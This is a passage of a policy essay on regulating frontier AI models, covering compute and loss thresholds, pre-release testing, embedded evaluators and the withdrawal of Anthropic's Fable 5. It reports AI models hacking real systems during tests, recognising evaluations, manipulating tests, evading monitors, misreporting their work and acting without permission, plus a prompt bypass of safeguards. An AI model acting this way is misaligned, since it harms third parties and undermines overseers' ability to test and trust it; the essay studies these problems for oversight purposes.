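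Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, raises the same problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, producing it took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The AI Act counts this compute, but Biden's executive order did not. Neither counted the compute used for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

The third change happens after training. A model can do more with the same weights if users let it think for longer or give it tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude much better at programming by connecting it to files and other software. A regulator who knows the exact training compute still doesn't know what the model can do with a command line and a large budget.

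Epoch AI expected the most capable models to keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute, and it thought a compute threshold could still identify which models deserve scrutiny. But it worried that the threshold might eventually stop doing even that.

### What efficiency does to a fixed threshold

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If C₀ is the compute that an ability requires today, then after t years it requires

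C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. At the chip prices used for the hypothetical model, and assuming they stay the same, the cost of reaching it falls just as fast:

| Years from now | Compute needed | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $125 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $21 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.5 million |
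| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.6 million |

The training compute needed for the ability falls below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months, and below the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues proposed after just over two and a half years. Because of this decline, they would also restrict research on training algorithms.

The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one of his invented examples, a method makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer with a few million dollars may therefore gain less from an improvement than a leading laboratory measures on its biggest models. But progress could also speed up. Lorica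 (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through work done by AI.

Whether a threshold should fall as algorithms improve depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it can help someone design a biological weapon, it stays just as dangerous when other developers build better models. The threshold should then fall roughly sixfold a year, which would quickly increase the number of developers it covers. If a model is dangerous because it can find software flaws that defenders don't yet know about, the danger may fade once defenders have the same tools. Heim and Koessler mention this kind of adaptation as a reason a threshold might rise, along with evidence that the models it covers are harmless. A single threshold can't both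 fall for biology and rise for hacking, but Biden's order at least had a separate, lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the leading models used. In two posts on December 4, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, co-founders of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the posts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier developers, both use a threshold of 10^26.

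The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Adding only reinforcement learning to the definition of training compute would therefore not have fixed the problem with the threshold.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought they had probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the threshold still covers the models with the most dangerous abilities, and the ones it misses are strong but were trained with somewhat less compute. The threshold's record would then be much better than the headline suggests, but that may not last. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

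McCandlish also wrote in a post that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone would have left out the Hugging Face case, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, the threshold missed one of the few cases where an unreleased model is known to have done real damage. But the models belonged to OpenAI, and McCandlish said that Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' training figures, so this claim is weaker evidence than his figures for Claude.

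Compute still matters to the companies. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at $125 million, would be little more than 1% of that quarter's bill. The rest pays for things like serving customers, running experiments and producing training data. A duty based on a company's total compute would have covered Anthropic easily, however much any one model used. It would also cover companies that merely serve many customers, but few of those are small.

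### Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more strong models between the two thresholds.

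David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, disagreed, saying on November 30 that the lower threshold would impose costs that big laboratories could absorb more easily than startups and independent developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later makes that gap look too large, since the gap is less than tenfold for most of the 2026 Claude models.

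The burden on a startup depends on the duty and on who counts as a large developer. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million in chip time. A $1 million safety case would add 8% to that, a meaningful expense for a startup, while filing a notice would add almost nothing. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 10^25 threshold with the same revenue cutoff would spare nearly all the companies Sacks has in mind, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

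The covered models would be less capable, as Sacks describes them, only relative to the frontier at the time. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a 10^25 FLOP run in two years will achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP today. A startup's model could then be behind the frontier and still more capable than most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The stronger objection to 10^25 is the regulator's workload. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. An agency could easily read 300 notices, but reviewing 300 safety cases in depth would take far more experts than most governments employ. But the models would come from far fewer companies (Anthropic alone released at least five versions of Claude in 2026), and one review might cover several related models.

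For a duty to notify the government and secure the weights, 10^25 looks like the better threshold. According to Anthropic's figures, the higher threshold already misses strong models, and the extra notices would be little burden. The case for requiring a licence at 10^25 is much weaker, because most of the additional models would be harmless and each would have to wait for approval.

### Pretraining loss as another early measure

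If training compute becomes less informative each year, regulators might use a measurement that accounts for better algorithms. The perplexity limit that Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) has this advantage. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, and unlike a benchmark, it has no set of questions that models eventually answer in full. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

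*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI figures that Pachocki published. The figures give the loss of 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November. If the recent rate continued, the loss would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

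The same figures suggest that loss can be a poor measure of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed how little loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, almost entirely through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so a regulator who watched only the loss would have thought that progress had almost stopped.

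Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's losses and comparing them, and OpenAI's, with scores on an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

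A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model will be strong, but a model with a higher loss may be strong too. This makes loss a poor first filter, because a first filter's most serious errors are the dangerous models it lets through.

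Loss is a better predictor over the most recent models. Among the Claude models of 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both a loss and a score, each released model has a lower loss and a higher score than the one before, from Fable 5 at 0.250 and 169.9 to Fable 5.2 at 0.237 and 179.4. An unreleased model from August is slightly out of order. But these models come from one company over a few months, and its methods may not have changed much in that time.

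Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a capability score look worse, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Companies can't simply compare their loss figures either, because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If one developer's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, that model's loss per token is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,800, that model's loss per token is 0.65, and it appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of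 tokens would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data, which would deal with most of the remaining differences.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss could make models more dangerous. A developer who reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic compared four models that had gone through similar later training. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice the test and may have behaved better because of it.

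Pachocki worries, conversely, that models with stronger pretraining do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it. OpenAI has found that its models can complete a wider range of tasks without writing out their reasoning as the loss falls. Both effects could be real, and four models from one company are too few to establish which is larger.

Loss also becomes available later than compute. A developer can forecast it from smaller runs, but can measure it only on a model that is already partly or fully trained. By the time the measured loss is low enough to cause concern, usable weights already exist. A developer could use loss to decide whether to stop before reinforcement learning makes the model even stronger, but it can't replace planned compute as the trigger for securing the weights.

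Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of finished models, such as a general capability score and tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. A capability score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but nobody could have measured either model's score until OpenAI had trained it.

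## Testing a finished model before release

The case for waiting until a model exists depends on whether capability evaluations are accurate enough, and on whether anyone acts on the results.

### From a possible harm to a release decision

A developer starts with a harm, such as criminals shutting down hospitals. It can't test for that harm directly, so it works out which ability the criminals lack and the model might supply. This might be breaking into a well-defended network without expert help. Staff then build tasks that require this ability, such as taking over a copy of real software with a known flaw, and write a program that checks whether each attempt worked. They get the best performance they can out of the model and compare it with a threshold set in advance. If the model falls short, the developer can release it normally. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards or withholds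 the model.

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean trying to get a model's best performance. A model that refuses every hacking task scores zero however skilled it is, so measuring its skill requires a version that doesn't refuse. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version as well as the final one. It also gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, the software that lets the model work with files and programs.

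Developers publish their test results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers cyber tests including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. OSS-Fuzz shares its name with a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software, and Firefox 147 is a version of the web browser. OpenAI's agents were attempting the ExploitGym benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face.

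Anthropic concluded that the new models had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released. They matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests, and Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the card. A regulator would want more than comparisons with older models, but they are still useful. If Mythos 5 was too dangerous to sell without restrictions, a model that is at least as good at hacking needs at least the same protection.

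That protection came from releasing one model in two forms. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same model without the relevant safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1. It therefore used the tests to help decide who got which version, not only whether to release the model.

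In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cyber tests. Those tests were designed to measure hacking skill rather than detect misbehaviour.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A test score can't settle how much danger is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate the question into three thresholds, each with a different job:

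| Threshold | What it limits | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | A very imperfect proxy for risk | A first filter for choosing which models to examine |
| Capability | What the trained model can do | May not keep risk at an acceptable level | The main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk | How likely and how severe the harm may be | Estimates are highly unreliable | A guide for setting capability thresholds |

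Other industries use risk thresholds directly. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. But when Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies had mostly defined their thresholds by what a model could do, and it was unclear whether those thresholds kept the risk acceptable.

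Koessler and colleagues recommend working backwards from an acceptable risk to an ability. Suppose that the public will tolerate at most one extra successful attack on a hospital every two years. The number of extra attacks in a year is

n × d × (1 − s)

where n is the number of criminal groups that try, d is how much the model raises each group's chance of success, and s is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. If 200 groups try and there are no safeguards, the limit is reached when d is 0.25 percentage points. If the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, d can be 2.5 percentage points. The capability threshold can therefore be ten times higher for a well-protected hosted model than for an unprotected one.

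These numbers are all invented, and a real regulator would struggle to find real ones. A benchmark score doesn't convert neatly into d, and only experience shows how many criminals will try. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a company facing a strict risk limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much, since the risk falls mostly on the public.

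OpenAI defines its highest cyber capability threshold, "Critical", in words. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes it as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On August 7, 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" this ability in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

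Treating "cannot rule out" as a failed test is a sensible way to handle an imperfect measurement, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks later, first to a limited set of organisations, and kept its most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI had also encrypted the saved versions of the model, isolated its development more strictly, monitored its full activity, and introduced an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. Crossing even the highest threshold led to more safeguards and a short delay. Whether that was the right outcome depends on how well the safeguards work, and measurements of that have errors too.

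### Tests that understate ability

A tester who finds no dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough. In 2025 METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, and used simple software to let the model act. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more effort would bring higher scores, and warned that testing abilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

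Chance alone can hide a rare ability. If a model succeeds at a hard task on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will fail n times in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2%. A tester who makes 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 500 is almost certain to see at least one. The tester would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. This calculation exaggerates the danger of attacks that are easy to detect, because defenders may notice the attacker long before the 500th attempt. It is about right for work that a criminal can do in private, such as looking for a flaw in a downloaded copy of a program.

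Computers can run the 149 attempts in parallel, so a short testing window most restricts the work people have to do, which is designing the tasks, fixing those that don't work and reading what the model did. A few weeks may be plenty to repeat an existing test but far too little to invent a new one.

A model's test results can depend a good deal on how evaluators interpret them. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, but warned that the measurement depended heavily on how METR chose to detect and treat cheating. Evaluators have to decide, for example, whether a run counts when a model gets the score without doing the task. METR had already noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour. Counting such runs as successes may make a model look more capable than it is, while counting them as failures may hide an ability that it didn't need to use.

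A model can also become more dangerous after it has passed its tests. If the developer trains it further, there are new weights to test, but nothing prompts a new test when a customer connects the old weights to better tools. The simplest remedy is to set the threshold low enough to allow for such improvements. If the danger begins when a model can solve 60% of the tasks, and better tools might add 15 percentage points, the threshold should be 45%. Some models that would never have become dangerous will then get the extra safeguards too.

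Tests can also overstate a model's danger. A practice network may have no security staff watching it, so a model that breaks into it might fail to break into a real hospital's network. Such a false alarm somewhat delays the developer and makes the model somewhat less useful to customers.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave better when there are signs that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a bigger problem for tests of alignment, which measure what a model tends to do, than for tests of skill, where the evaluator asks the model to do something dangerous and scores the result. But a model could also hold back on a test of skill.

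Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. Another joint study found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader will reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders want. The training that makes a model useful may therefore make its test results less trustworthy. The same doubt applies to Claude Fable 5.2's good score in Anthropic's audit.

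The earlier illustration of a regulator choosing between blocking a run and testing later shows how much this could matter. With strong security, testing was better when the test missed 20% of dangerous models. Suppose that 30% of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well throughout. The share that the test misses is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

and the expected loss rises from 4.8 to about 9.4, against an expected benefit of 8.82. Blocking the run becomes slightly better. Nobody knows the true figure, and a model might recognise some tests and not others. But a fairly modest amount of evasion can cancel the advantage of waiting.

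Testers have been able to catch this partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but that may be getting harder. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning than its predecessor did, and that it can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. In the same evaluations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. So a model can behave better on tests even as testers become less able to check why.

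A model doesn't always act more carefully when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's four serious incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, and it attacked real systems. A developer therefore needs evidence from ordinary work as well as from tests. Internal deployment provides plenty of this evidence, but any harm the model causes at that stage is real.

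Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons for outsiders to start testing before a model is final. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, and much depends on the company's own safeguards, such as whether its monitors cover everything and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. No model's score would have reflected the duty officer's decision to let the test continue.

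### Thirty days and an unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks companies for up to 30 days' voluntary access before release. The full 30 days would be less than half the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, and companies may offer less.

The order left the details to a framework, which the administration had not released to the public as of mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a company that joined could still share a model with a foreign government. The last point matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs its own tests of American models.

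The order creates no compulsory licence, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that have seen this have good reason to treat such a request as a condition of release.

It would be an unusual licence, because the developer has to guess the criteria. An ordinary licence has published criteria, so a developer knows what to prepare and can complain if officials apply them unfairly. Officials also can't insist on seeing a model that a company keeps to itself, as a real licensing office could. Secrecy is reasonable when it protects the content of a dangerous test, but it is much harder to justify for the list of models that the government expects to see or the length of the wait.

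### Evaluators inside the companies

Another way to deal with short testing windows is to let outsiders work inside the company while it develops its models. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. It said evaluators need expertise as well as independence, which means they should not own shares in the company.

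Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the study of its research speed had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves evidence on which experts might disagree.

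OpenAI announced its own programme in November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Apollo will assess whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These studies begin before a model is finished, so they can catch problems that a test at release would miss.

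The agreements limit what the evaluators can publish:

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, under rules set for the project | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; special rules cover conversations with staff |
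| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing about models used only inside the company |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for using what OpenAI employees say in conversation. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, but an evaluator may still have to publish a conclusion without much of its supporting evidence.

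The restriction on Transluce is more troubling. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that the organisation will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only on released models. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. Under the same terms, an evaluator who had discovered its behaviour could have warned a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but could not have published the result.

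Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers the promise unmet. Many safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The pilot may still lead to something better, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment in early 2027.

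Funding is a further difficulty, because a firm that earns a large part of its income from one developer has an obvious reason not to upset it. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond its computing and office costs. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each of these two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

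Outsiders can still be critical under such arrangements. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, but judged that the company's report lacked adequate evidence for this. A month later, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers can give more weight to criticism published under Anthropic's newer terms than to praise published under OpenAI's.

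### The pressure to release

None of these evaluators can stop a release. Unless the government intervenes, the developer decides, and it has usually spent a great deal of money by the time the test results arrive. Many people expect a developer in that position to explain away a bad result.

Sunk costs can change a developer's best decision as well as a regulator's. Suppose that a model will cost $125 million to train and bring in $300 million, and that the company expects accidents with it to cost $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Before training, the company expects to lose $25 million on the project, so it cancels. After training, the $125 million is spent either way, so releasing the model leaves the company $100 million better off than shelving it. Rivals and investors add to the pressure to release. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in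 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October launch in ChatGPT and Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

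This is good evidence for late testing. By studying the finished model's behaviour, OpenAI found that the new version was less honest than the old one before any customer did. A figure for planned compute could not have revealed this, and a test of hacking skill would not have either.

A single case of a developer shelving a model that failed its tests refutes the claim that a developer who has paid for training will always release the model, but it doesn't show how often developers hold back such models. A company could release nine of every ten models that failed, and the public might hear only about the one it shelved. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need to know how many models had failed, how many of those the company released, and whether it had relaxed the tests in the meantime.

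Circumstances also made this decision easier than some future ones will be. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and expected its next models to be more capable. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. After a summer of embarrassing incidents, another one could have hurt the company badly. The model also had faults that customers dislike, since programmers have little use for an assistant that misreports its work. Safety and profit conflict more when a model is pleasant to use and dangerously good at something, or when a developer has nothing else to sell and a rival is a month ahead.

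Anthropic faced something closer to the first of those conflicts when it decided in spring 2026 not to release Mythos publicly. In at least two cases, then, a leading company gave up sales because of what its tests found. Both companies chose their own tests, set their own standards and could have decided otherwise without breaking any licensing rule. A government that relies on late checks would do better to require that someone outside the company see a failed result before release, while the developer can still keep the model on its own servers.

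## Withdrawing a model after release, and liability for harm

A developer can release a dangerous model because tests missed the danger, or despite results that showed it. Someone then has to notice the danger and limit the damage. How much they can undo depends mainly on whether the weights have left the developer's servers.

### Restricting a hosted model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave the first systematic account of what a developer can do after releasing a model. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company lets customers make more requests per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent. Opposition forces then use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company responds by lowering the limit again for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

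Besides limiting how often people use a model, a developer can block or admit particular users, remove features or filter answers, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. These are the main options in rough order of difficulty, with published weights added at the end:

| Step | What the developer does | What harmless users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the filters | Changes software on its own servers | Answers to some legitimate requests |
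| Limit who may use the model | Blocks some accounts, or admits only those on a list | All access, for anyone left out |
| Switch the model off | Stops serving it | The whole model, and any product that depends on it |
| Recall published weights | Asks websites to remove the file | Little, because the copies keep working |

Every step except the recall happens on machines that the developer owns or rents, so engineers can carry it out quickly. Avoiding harm to customers is harder. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, but few customers had built anything on either. For models that people rely on, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to sign contracts that let them restrict access, and to arrange substitutes in advance. They also note that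 a developer who withdraws a model may lose customers to a less careful rival.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon used prompts to get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

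At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person, in any country, use either model. The company risked criminal charges if it disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

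The two sides disagree about what led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. According to David Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which revealed minor, already known flaws.

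Anthropic later tested the claim on eight other models, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable took away little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. But officials reasonably worried about more than this one technique. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a complete bypass would have given the public what Anthropic considered the best hacking model available.

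On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and users got the model back on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

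The case shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, provided the developer obeys. But the order was much broader than its purpose. Officials were worried about hacking, but people who used the model to write letters or analyse data lost access as well. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. A better filter eventually settled the dispute over Fable, and a list of approved users began Mythos's return. O'Brien and colleagues had described both measures in 2023 as alternatives to a shutdown.

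Fable had also been public for only three days, the same as Galactica, and its users could go back to Opus 4.8. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for two years would be much harder.

Even so, the shutdown had significant drawbacks. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Selected organisations had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their software, and they lost access for two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models, because Washington can't switch those models off. One of these developers, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 the next day. It must have trained the model earlier, but Lawfare reported that it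 advertised access without borders.

### Using export law to recall a model

Much of the imprecision came from the law the government used. Congress had not given any agency the power to recall an AI model, so the Commerce Department turned to export controls. The department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. But export law sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model.

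The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order covered foreigners from every country.

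A user who queries a model has also probably not received an export, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The department concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

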